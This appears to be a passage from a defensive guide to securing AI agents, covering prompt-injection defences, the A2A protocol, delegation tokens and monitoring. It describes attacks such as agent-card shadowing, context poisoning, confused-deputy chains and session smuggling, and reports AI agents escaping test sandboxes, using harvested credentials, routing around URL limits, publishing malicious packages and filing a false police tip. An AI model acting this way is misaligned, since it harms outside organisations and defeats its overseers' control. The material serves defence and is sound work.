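*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a less favourable result on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. The difference may come from the tasks, because an assistant that pays a bill has to take the amount and the payee from a document that someone else wrote, and a strict policy will often block payments based on such values. A firm considering this kind of design should therefore test it on its own work, with the policies on.

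Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it. If the secret causes CaMeL to skip the step, the variable keeps its old value and label. That unchanged value can reveal the result of a test on the secret, such as whether an account balance is above a certain figure, and CaMeL will release it as public. One such result reveals little, but CaMeL reruns plans that fail, and those reruns could leak a secret piece by piece. To exploit this, an attacker would need a plan with a suitable structure, and CaMeL keeps the attacker's text away from the model that writes the plan.

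Several related systems make different compromises. Narisetty and colleagues compare them, and Garby and colleagues add their own.

| System | What it enforces | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A fixed plan, and permitted recipients for each value | No successful attacks of the kind it covers | The firm has to rewrite the agent |
| FIDES | Labels for trust and secrecy, checked before sensitive actions | Mathematical proof for one fixed design of agent | In its deployed form, data without a label counts as trusted |
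| Progent | Rules for each tool call | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Only partly covers data leaks, and a model writes the rules |
| LLMbda | Labels on every value | Machine-checked proof; 2 successes in 1,296 attacked runs | Results from banking tasks only |

Progent is the easiest of these for a firm to add, because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Rashidi reports that a strict policy in a similar system cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, as long as nobody compromised the software enforcing it. He also points out that all the controls he reviewed depend on the policy being correct. If a firm's policy mistakenly let customer records go to any address, none of these systems would block the transfer.

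Most of these results come from fixed lists of attacks, the kind of test that made the twelve earlier defences look strong. The study of those twelve didn't include CaMeL, and five of the people who ran it had also helped to design CaMeL. A rule is harder to attack than a detector because a persuasive message doesn't change the rule, but an attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rule permits.

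Narisetty and colleagues ran a small preliminary test of this with Progent, using a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaging three runs. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attack designed for a particular defence ought to do at least as well as a general one, so theirs was probably not very strong. They acknowledge that a better optimised attack might still get through.

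The kitchen equipment firm can use the main idea without installing any of these systems. Its developer could write the parcel plan above as ordinary code, limit the model to picking out the order number, with no access to tools, and pass any message that doesn't fit the plan to a member of staff.

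## Connecting agents to one another

The parcel plan sends a tracking number to the carrier's agent and puts the answer into a letter to the customer. The two agents communicate through A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes that version as the first stable release. MuleSoft, whose software connects business applications, still used it in the A2A connector it released on 2 November. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that the protocol was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation.

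### One parcel, from agent card to reply

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The support agent's software fetches the carrier's agent card, usually from a standard address on the carrier's website. The firm could also find the card in a catalogue or enter its address by hand.
2. If the card carries a signature, the software checks it.
3. The software reads which forms of authentication the carrier accepts and obtains a credential. This happens outside A2A, for example at the carrier's authorization server.
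4. The software sends a message containing the tracking number, with the credential in the request's header. The carrier must authenticate this request and every later one.
5. The carrier's agent answers directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "input required".
6. When the task is complete, the software collects the result, which A2A calls an artifact. It might contain "at the Leeds depot, delivery tomorrow".

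A shortened version of the carrier's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Parcel agent",
  "description": "Finds parcels and reports delays",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "track",
      "name": "Track a parcel",
      "description": "Finds a parcel by its tracking number",
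      "tags": ["parcels"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The full card also lists the accepted forms of authentication and any signatures. The "skills" field describes what the agent can do, but it doesn't grant permission to do it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing in OAuth connects a token's scopes to an agent's skills, so the carrier has to decide for itself which scope permits tracking.

To check a signature, the software first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and the signatures removed. Without this step, a harmless difference in spacing would make a genuine signature fail. The software then checks the signature with the carrier's public key. The card can include a web address for that key, but a forger can sign a false card with his own key and include the address where he publishes it. The signature will then be valid, so the firm should get the carrier's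 key separately, perhaps when it signs the contract, and accept no other.

If the parcel takes a day to trace, the support agent's software can keep checking the task's status or give the carrier a web address for updates. Anyone who discovers that address could send a false update, so the software must check the credential sent with each update. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recommends a different secret for each address the software registers. He also advises the carrier to give the same answer about a task that doesn't exist and a task that belongs to another shop. Otherwise, a caller could work out which task identifiers are in use.

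A2A leaves many of the security decisions to the two companies:

| Stage | What version 1.0 settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent | The card's format and usual address | Which catalogues to trust |
| Signature | How to sign and check a card | Whether to sign it, and whose key to trust |
| Authentication | The carrier must authenticate every request | How the firm gets its credential, and how long the credential lasts |
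| Authorization | The carrier must check every request and show callers only their own tasks | What each caller may do |
| The work | The format of messages and the states of a task | What a skill covers, and whom the carrier's agent consults |
| Approval during a task | A state that signals that the agent needs it | Who approves, and how any credential reaches the agent |

Two companies can follow the specification and still have a weak connection. For example, the carrier could leave its card unsigned, accept a fixed API key and let that key track every shop's parcels, as long as its own policy allows this. Old software can also cause trouble, because a request without a version header counts as version 0.3, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Cards could carry signatures in version 0.3, but the exact procedure for producing and checking them came with version 1.0.

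### False and copied agent cards

The support agent's software uses the card to decide where to send its requests. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, warns that someone who substitutes a card can redirect requests to another server, remove an authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Developers must turn on signing and checking separately in AG2, so a carrier may sign its card while the firm's software does not check the signature.

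Ghumare describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks has identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where requests are sent. If the support agent's software accepted such a copy of the carrier's card, it would send tracking numbers to the attacker. It might also send its access token, which the attacker could use at the real carrier if it were a bearer token. In context poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions or example requests. The client agent reads them while choosing which agent to use, before it has sent any agent a task.

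The owner of a lookalike website can have a valid certificate and sign his card correctly. The signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it, but not that the holder is the carrier. Otsuka and colleagues add that agents' owners write the cards themselves, and no third party confirms the claims about the agent.

The kitchen equipment firm has only one carrier, so its agent doesn't need to search for others. The firm can fix the carrier's web address and signing key in its settings and have ordinary code read the card, so the descriptions never need to reach the model. If the carrier moves its agent to a new address, the exchange will fail until someone at the firm confirms the change, which is a minor inconvenience with a supplier that rarely moves. A firm whose agents choose among hundreds of suppliers can't check each one this way. It needs a catalogue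 whose operator verifies the companies listed, but A2A has no standard registry.

### Using another agent's authority

Suppose the firm adds a refunds agent that can pay customers up to £200, and lets the support agent pass it tasks. A stranger's message leads the support agent to request a refund. The refunds agent correctly authenticates the caller as the firm's own support agent, and pays. The stranger has triggered a payment without contacting the refunds agent. The refunds agent is a confused deputy, because it used its permission to make refunds on behalf of an agent that had no such permission.

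AppOmni, which sells security for business applications, demonstrated this kind of attack in November 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for internal help desks. By default, ServiceNow's agents could discover one another and work together. AppOmni's researcher planted instructions in a record that a fairly harmless agent would read. That agent then recruited a more powerful one, which could copy or change other records. The agents used the permissions of the employee who had started the task, so instructions planted by an attacker with a basic account could run with an administrator's permissions if an administrator's agent read them. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow regarded the agents' cooperation as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommended requiring supervision for powerful agents and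 putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

The firm's policy already requires refund requests to go to a member of staff, but that rule helps only if it also covers requests between agents. The refunds agent's gateway should check who wanted the refund as well as which agent passed the request on. Rashidi reviews a system called SEAgent that treats such cases as a confused deputy problem. SEAgent tracks how information flows between agents and tools, and uses that record to decide whether to permit an action.

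Some models may also comply more readily with another agent than with a person. Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to get 18 models to install and run malware. In the latest version of their results, 17 models did so after a direct injection, 15 after retrieving a poisoned document, and all 18 when another agent requested the same commands. So only one model refused the direct attack but complied with another agent. The first version, which people still quote, showed a much wider gap, with 41% of 17 models vulnerable to direct injection and 82% to requests from other agents. Both versions count vulnerable models, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt will succeed.

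One plausible reason for such compliance is that models learn to help whoever has the user's role. A2A assigns that role to the calling agent, so the carrier's agent may treat the support agent's message much like a customer's.

Harold Triedman and colleagues showed in 2025 that a group of agents can do what its members would refuse to do individually. They attacked systems built with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in which a coordinating agent divides work among specialists. One agent read a malicious file or web page whose text resembled an error message. It reported the error to the coordinator, which asked an agent that could run code to fix it, and that agent ran the attacker's program. Each agent did a reasonable part of the work without having to recognise or agree to the attacker's goal, so testing every agent separately could miss this weakness. The experiments used models from 2025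 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current models, but the division of work that made the attack possible is still common.

### Extra requests over several turns

A malicious or hijacked remote agent can also spread its requests over a conversation. It could start by asking for a postcode, as an honest agent might, then ask for the customer's telephone number "for the driver" and later for her order history "for an insurance claim". Each request may look reasonable by itself, and the earlier answers make the next one look like part of the same task.

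Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, demonstrated a version of this in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. It built a financial assistant on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it consult a malicious research assistant through A2A. Before delivering the research, the malicious agent asked further questions, and the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. In a second demonstration, the extra messages got the financial assistant to buy shares that the user hadn't asked for. A user who saw only the final answer would not have known about the exchange. The demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it would. They didn't depend on a flaw in A2A, which permits such conversations by design.

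The firm can limit what its agent discloses, however many questions the carrier's agent asks. Ordinary code could allow the support agent to send only a tracking number and a postcode, and pass any other question to a member of staff. The firm can also limit the reply. A2A can carry structured data, so the firm could ask for a date and a delivery status from a fixed list, and its software would discard anything else before the model reads it. If a delivery problem wasn't on the list, the customer would have to wait for a person to read the carrier's explanation.

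A remote agent that needs more authority, such as a credential or someone's approval, can also put the task into a state called "authorization required" and explain why. If the calling agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The specification recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that asked, through a separate secure channel, because any agent that passed it along in a message could read it.

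Ghumare stresses that this state doesn't authorize anything, and that an approval for one interruption doesn't cover later messages in the same task. The safest rule for the support agent is that it can never supply a credential. If the carrier's agent asks for one, a staff member should call the carrier on a known number, because the message in the task may come from an attacker.

### Text that spreads from agent to agent

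Harmful text can spread beyond the agent that first reads it. Suppose the carrier's reply contains planted instructions, and the support agent's software saves that reply as a delivery note in the customer's record. The sales chatbot reads delivery notes and can change all 40,000 customer records. The carrier has no connection to the chatbot, but its text has now reached an agent whose account has more authority than the support agent's.

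A simple calculation shows when such text would keep spreading. If each affected agent passes it to k others, and each of those follows and repeats it with probability p, then one affected agent produces on average

R = k × p

newly affected agents. With four contacts and a 30% chance for each, R is 1.2, and the number of new cases grows from one round to the next. If better training reduces the chance to 20%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of five before it dies out. If the firm instead keeps the 30% chance but cuts each agent's contacts to two, R falls to 0.6 and the average outbreak to 2.5 agents.

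This assumes that all agents are equally vulnerable and that the text never reaches the same agent twice. Real groups are more uneven, and a shared database or memory can expose every agent that uses it to the same text. Still, a firm usually has more control over k than over p, because it decides which agents can communicate and what they may store. Limiting a connection to fixed values instead of free text can stop the text from passing through it.

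### Narrowing authority over three hops

A delegation chain runs from the person who gave authority through each agent that passed it on. The usual safety rule, called scope attenuation, is that each agent may pass on only the authority it holds, and preferably less. Suppose Marta's login at the carrier covers all the firm's parcels, and the carrier's agent has to ask an agent at one of its depots about the casserole dish.

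| Hop | Who receives the authority | Permitted actions | Parcels | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Marta | Track, redirect, claim compensation | All the firm's parcels | When she signs out |
| 1 | Support agent | Track, redirect | The two in record 18204 | 10:57 |
| 2 | Carrier's agent | Track | The casserole dish | 10:52 |
| 3 | Depot's agent | Read the latest scan | The casserole dish | 10:47 |

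If Sₙ is the authority at hop n and Rₙ₊₁ is what the next agent asks for, the next agent should receive

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∩ Rₙ₊₁

which is the part of its request that the previous agent was also allowed to do. If the depot's agent asks to redirect the parcel, it gets nothing, because the carrier's agent may only track it. If it asks to read the scans of every parcel in the building, it gets the scan of the casserole dish.

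Narrowing tokens limits what agents further down the chain can do, but it doesn't protect the agents above them from the replies they receive. The depot's agent could reply with an instruction to redirect the parcel. If the carrier's agent repeats that instruction, the support agent, which has permission to redirect parcels, may follow it. The firm needs both the narrow tokens and the limits on replies.

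### Why OAuth doesn't enforce the rule

OAuth was designed for one application acting for one user at one service. When the carrier's agent contacts the depot, it will probably use its own account there instead of authority from Marta. That account may read every parcel in the building. The depot's authorization server has no record of the narrow token that the firm's agent used, so it can't compare that token's permissions with the account's.

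Token exchange could carry more of the history. The "act" claim that identifies the support agent in a single exchange can contain another "act" claim, which names the agent before it:

```json
{
  "iss": "carrier-login",
  "aud": "depot",
  "sub": "marta",
  "act": {
    "sub": "carrier-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "scan.read"
}
```

The outer "act" names the carrier's agent, which is making the current request, and the inner one names the support agent. But under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, applications shouldn't use the inner names to decide on access. The standard also doesn't require the new scope to be narrower than the old one.

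The depot also has to trust the carrier's account. The carrier's server signed the whole token, so a dishonest carrier, or an attacker who had compromised the server, could name Marta in a request she had nothing to do with. Otsuka and colleagues discuss proposals in which each agent signs a record of who gave it authority and to whom it passed that authority. Anyone in the chain could then check every step, but the proposals weren't ready for production when Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

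Even a complete and accurate chain may be hard to check, because companies name their permissions differently. The firm's server may have a permission called "parcels.track", and the depot may have one called "scan.read". A person can see that the second is probably part of the first, but a program can't unless the companies have agreed on what the names cover. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a shared vocabulary as one of two reasons why attenuation is hard to enforce. The other is that no widely used token format carries a verifiable chain.

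### Transaction tokens and other drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been working on parts of this problem. Its transaction tokens are meant for requests that pass through many services inside one company. When the support agent's request reaches the carrier, a central service would exchange the agent's access token for a short-lived transaction token. The new token identifies the whole transaction and records who made the request, its purpose and its details, such as the tracking number. Each service passes the token on and can check its own part of the work against it. The central service signs the token, so a compromised service can't change the tracking number without the next service detecting it.

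The design also keeps the original access token out of the carrier's internal systems, where more programs could leak it. But a transaction token works only among services that trust the same central service. It preserves the limits set at the start but doesn't by itself tighten them at every hop. An agent that creates a new subtask may need authority that nobody foresaw when the transaction began.

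For requests between companies, a related IETF draft on identity chaining combines token exchange with a signed statement. The firm's authorization server would issue a statement about Marta and her agent, and the carrier's server would issue its own token in exchange. The carrier's server still sets what that token permits, so the firm has to agree with the carrier in advance that the server won't add permissions. Both documents were working drafts in 2025, so a firm should check their current status before asking a supplier to support them.

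A broader draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design for agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe two additions to SPIFFE's certificates. One is a signed proof sent with each request, similar to DPoP's, that services further along the chain can also check. The other ties an agent's credential to the person or organization that owns the agent, so that a chain of requests can be traced to someone accountable. In April 2026, AIMS was an individual submission that the IETF hadn't adopted as a standard, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The payments company Block already runs the underlying combination of SPIFFE, OAuth and the IETF's related workload standards in production. Those parts are therefore usable now, but Block's deployment doesn't test the unfinished rules for delegation.

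### Five gaps, and the case for existing standards

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and identified five problems that they think current technology doesn't solve:

| Gap | Problem | What helps in part |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A valid credential doesn't show whether the agent is following its owner or an attacker | Rules that block forbidden actions |
| Recursive delegation | After three or four hops, nobody can prove which person authorised an action | Token exchange for one hop; draft standards for more |
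| Identity integrity | Hundreds of copies can use one agent's credential, or one agent can present another's | Credentials tied to particular hardware |
| Governance | Firms set rules for agents they can't observe | Tokens tied to a key; immediate notice when access ends |
| Sustainability | Checks on every action may cost too much across large numbers of agents | Lighter checks for low-risk actions |

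They argue that more engineering alone won't close these gaps. Governance is difficult partly because strict rules can backfire. If a firm blocks every agent without an approved credential, staff may move useful but unapproved agents to systems that nobody monitors. They also cite a survey by Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organizations had full visibility of communication between agents. The survey supports the claim that such traffic is poorly monitored, but Gravitee sells software for managing connections between programs and so benefits from that conclusion.

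The five gaps call for different responses. The firm can address the intent gap only by limiting what each agent can do, because no credential shows whose instructions an agent is following. Recursive delegation looks more like an engineering and coordination problem, which companies could address by agreeing on a token format and a shared vocabulary. The concern about cost is still mostly a forecast, and Otsuka and colleagues call for baseline measurements.

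South's opposing view, that existing standards work well within one organization, is strongest where that organization runs its own authorization server. If the support agent and the refunds agent both get their tokens from the firm's server, that server receives each request, recognizes all the scopes and can reject any request for a token broader than the last one. The standards don't require this check, but the firm can add it. The firm can also collect both agents' records in one place.

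None of this extends to the carrier. The firm can't make the carrier's server narrow a token, and it may never learn that a depot's agent was involved. The firm can instead treat the carrier as the end of the chain. It can give the carrier an account that can only track parcels, send only the tracking number and, where necessary, a postcode, and rely on the contract for everything beyond that. If the carrier also offers an ordinary tracking service that returns a status for a tracking number, the firm may not need to deal with the carrier's agent at all.

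## Monitoring what the account does

The kitchen equipment firm can't see what happens inside the carrier's systems, but it can record what its own agents send and receive. It will need those records to tell whether a request came from a stolen credential, a planted message or an agent that did more than it was asked to, because the request can be the same in all three cases.

### What to record for each action

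If the support agent opens record 27511 while answering a message, the firm's gateway should write an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent | Which program to stop |
| User | None, inbox work | Whether a member of staff asked for this |
| Task | 5107, parcel question | What else the agent did for the same job |
| Tool call | Read customer record 27511 | What the agent tried to do |
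| Token identifier | T-904 | What else someone did with the same credential |
| Source of the text | Message M-7731 and its sender | Who could have influenced the agent |
| Result | Allowed, one record returned | Whether the attempt succeeded |

Ordinary logs have no field for the text that prompted a request. Such a field would be hard to fill in, because the model takes in everything as one sequence and nobody can be sure which sentence prompted the request. The gateway should therefore list every outside text the agent has read since the task began, and any stored notes it loaded from earlier tasks.

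The log entry should record the token's identifier, not the token itself, because anyone who finds a live bearer token in a log can use it. The log should also include refused requests, since a series of them may be the only sign that an agent is trying to go beyond its task. The firm can't rely on replaying the task later to find out what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a May 2026 NIST workshop, notes that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

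Keeping this evidence can conflict with privacy. If the firm empties the support mailbox every month to limit what the agent can read, "M-7731" will soon refer to a message that no longer exists. The firm could keep a copy where no agent can read it, but it would then hold customers' messages for longer. A lawyer's summary in the National Law Review advises companies to resolve such conflicts before an incident.

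### Keeping the records away from the agent

The agent's software usually keeps its own log of what the model read, how it reasoned and which tools it called. This log is the best evidence of why the agent did something, but weaker evidence of what happened. It contains no trace of a thief using the agent's token elsewhere, or of the agent itself acting through a route the software doesn't log, as in the coding session whose paid requests appeared only on the bill.

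The agent can also be wrong about what it is doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a real public directory. The prompt had wrongly said that the model had no internet access. The model recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Its own description of its actions is therefore of an exercise, although the package ran on 15 real computers.

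In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's description of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence. The evidence comes from the systems that received the requests. The database company logs which token read which record, the authorization server logs who it issued the token to, and the mail provider logs which messages arrived and left. The firm can copy all three logs to a store that no agent's account can write to.

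It can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before. If eₙ is entry n and H is the function that makes fingerprints, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so the firm should save the latest fingerprint somewhere else each day.

### One leak in three logs

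Suppose customer 27511 complains that a stranger has her new address. The leak happened before the firm installed its gateway, so investigators have only the three outside logs:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Authorization server | Issued token T-904 to the support agent for one hour |
| 10:40:31 | Mail provider | Message M-7731 arrived from an outside address |
| 10:42:07 | Customer database | Token T-904 read record 27511 from the firm's server |
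| 10:42:40 | Mail provider | Support agent sent a reply to M-7731 |

Investigators start with the database, which shows a single read of her record that month. The authorization server links the token used for that read to the support agent. The request came from the firm's own server, and 33 seconds later the agent replied to a message that wasn't from her, which suggests that the agent made the request, not a thief with a copied token. The investigators open that message and find planted instructions, then find her address in the agent's reply.

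The database and mail logs share no task number, so the investigators matched them by time. If the agent had been answering four messages in that minute, they would have had to read all four.

Suppose the support agent, the sales chatbot and the accounting job all used key 3. The database entry would read "key 3 read record 27511", and the authorization server would have no entry because nobody had requested a token. The text of the reply would still point to the support agent. But if no email contained the address, the firm couldn't tell which program had opened the record, or whether a thief had.

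When an agent uses an employee's login, it is also unclear which of the two acted, as Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage points out in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

### Signals of each kind of abuse

| Abuse | Signal | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Token used from a new network address | Database, authorization server | The firm moved its server |
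| Stolen credential | Record read with no message or staff request to explain it | Database and gateway together | The gateway failed to log a task |
| Planted instructions | Data sent to a new destination | Mail provider, gateway | A new customer wrote in |
| Planted instructions | Record doesn't belong to the sender | Database and mail together | A husband asked about his wife's order |
| Agent beyond its task | Several refusals, then another route to the same thing | Gateway | A tool's description is wrong |
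| Agent beyond its task | Use of a credential nobody assigned to it | Authorization server, application | A developer was testing |

A signal's value depends on what the agent normally does. The support agent writes to new addresses all day, so a new destination is weak evidence of misuse by itself. The stock-report agent writes only to staff, so one message to an outside address would justify stopping the agent.

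Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 on its own tests shows why it matters to record refused requests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour reported was what the company calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Several models used free link-shortening services to get around limits on the web addresses they could open. A gateway that recorded both the refused address and the shortened one that followed could have linked the two requests.

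Some overreach can be detected only by monitoring the agent itself. In the same report, Mythos 5 took access tokens that a local government's property map gives to visitors' browsers and used them to query the map's server directly. The server had issued those tokens for public use, so they would not have revealed the overreach. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and identities may also miss planted instructions.

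### Decoy credentials and records

A decoy, or canary, is a credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. The firm could put a fake key in the coding assistant's folder that opens nothing but sends an alert if someone tries it. It could also plant a fake supplier password in an old email. An attempt to use that password would suggest that someone had searched the inbox and was trying to get into other systems.

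Decoys can also go into the database. Suppose the firm adds 100 invented customers to its 40,000 real ones. A thief who copies everything is certain to read them. If he copies k records at random, the chance that he reads at least one decoy is about

P = 1 − (1 − 100/40,100)ᵏ

The chance of taking at least one decoy is 53% for 300 records and 92% for 1,000. It is only 0.25% for the single record in the leak above, so decoys are much better at revealing bulk theft than at revealing a planted message that targets one customer.

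Decoys should rarely cause false alarms, but a nightly backup job that reads every record will trigger one each time unless the firm exempts it. An attacker can also find a decoy without setting it off. The agent in GitGuardian's ARTEX test found credentials but declined to use them, so decoys that send an alert only when someone signs in would not have detected its search.

### Behavioural baselines

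A baseline describes an account's normal activity so that software can report departures from it. Suppose the support agent reads an average of 300 records a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 390 records. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, chance alone sets it off about once every two years, though real businesses have unusually busy days more often than a bell curve predicts.

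A thief who reads 50 extra records a day raises the daily average to 350, and the alarm goes off on about one day in eleven. At that rate he would need 800 days to copy the database, so the firm would have many chances to catch him. But if the software recalculates the average every month, it will count his reads as normal and raise the alarm threshold to 440.

Comparing the number of records an agent reads with the number of messages it receives detects theft better than counting records alone. Both numbers rise after a product recall, whereas a thief reads records without any matching messages. The firm also needs a separate baseline for each agent, which is impossible if agents share a key. Mitiga's executive recommends building the baseline from the applications' logs, because the vendor of a hosted agent keeps the agent's own logs.

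Published detection and false-alarm rates for decoys and baselines on agent accounts are hard to find. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new detection tools blocked every case in the company's October report, but the company already knew about those cases. The article also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every action would have caught them all too.

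### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the firm grows until its agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Harmful actions per day: 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1
- True alerts per day: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, or one about every ten and a half days
- False alerts per day: 9,999.9 × 0.01, or about 100

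Only about one alert in 1,050 is real, and checking them all at five minutes each takes more than eight hours a day. Perfect detection would hardly help, because there would still be 100 false alerts a day and only one real alert every ten days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave one false alert a day, and about 9% of alerts would then be real.

Requiring two different signals before flagging an action can reduce false alarms. If each signal detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they detect about 90% and flag 0.01%. But errors often aren't independent. For example, when a family shares one order, a reply may go to a new address and concern a record that isn't the sender's, which sets off both signals for the same harmless reason.

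In measurements, Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents missed 17% of overreach and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those rates, the firm would get 40 false alerts a day and one true alert about every 12 days.

The calculation treats each action separately, but a theft usually involves many actions. Grouping alerts by token or task makes a thief who copies 3,000 records stand out, but an injected request for one record may still produce only one of the hundred alerts.

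Serious incidents can be far rarer than one in 100,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review that found four incidents, or one for every 120 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false alerts. The firm can't directly apply the review's incident rate, because the review may have missed some incidents and a transcript can contain many actions.

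People who see mostly false alerts may dismiss a real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the company's automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

Monitoring software can act without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic's new monitor for tests, for example, blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. But if every alert ended a task, a firm with 100 false alarms a day would stop 100 legitimate tasks. It could reserve automatic stops for signals that seldom have an innocent cause, such as the use of a decoy key, and send other alerts to staff, ranked by how much the account can access.

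### When AI developers' agents entered outside systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered or misused other organisations' systems during tests. These cases give some idea of how long such activity can go unnoticed.

| Case | What the agents reached | Who noticed | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Live internal systems | Hugging Face | Within days |
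| Australian Medicare portal, June | Public and non-public files, but no patient records, according to OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review | After 83 days |
| Three companies, from April | Credentials, internal systems and several hundred database rows | Anthropic, in a later review | About three to four months after the earliest incident, for those Anthropic could reach |
| Philadelphia police website, July | A public form for tips about unsolved murders | Anthropic, in a later review | After 81 days |

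In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got past blocks on a government statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September. OpenAI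 said it spent the time between discovering the intrusion and notifying the agency "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

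After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. One model took credentials and reached a database of live business data. Another published a malicious package and used credentials it collected from a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything.

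Anthropic says it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. The package directory's own security system was much faster, removing the malicious package after about an hour.

In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. No break-in was involved. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to the police department's statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified police on 7 October. The often-quoted 72 days is the time Anthropic took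 to discover the tip. Police were notified after 81 days, almost as long as Services Australia waited.

Both public bodies could check what the developers said against their own records. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Philadelphia police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam. Services Australia searched its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described.

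It was still doing so on 18 September. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, which Mitiga's executive calls typical, the entries for 19 June would have disappeared the day before. At the companies Anthropic notified on 27 July, a 90-day log would have gone back only to 28 April. The kitchen equipment firm should keep its access logs for at least a year, because another company's agent could enter its web shop months before the firm receives any warning. It should also publish an address for security notices and have someone check it every day.

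### The practices of 16 October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The document covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them.

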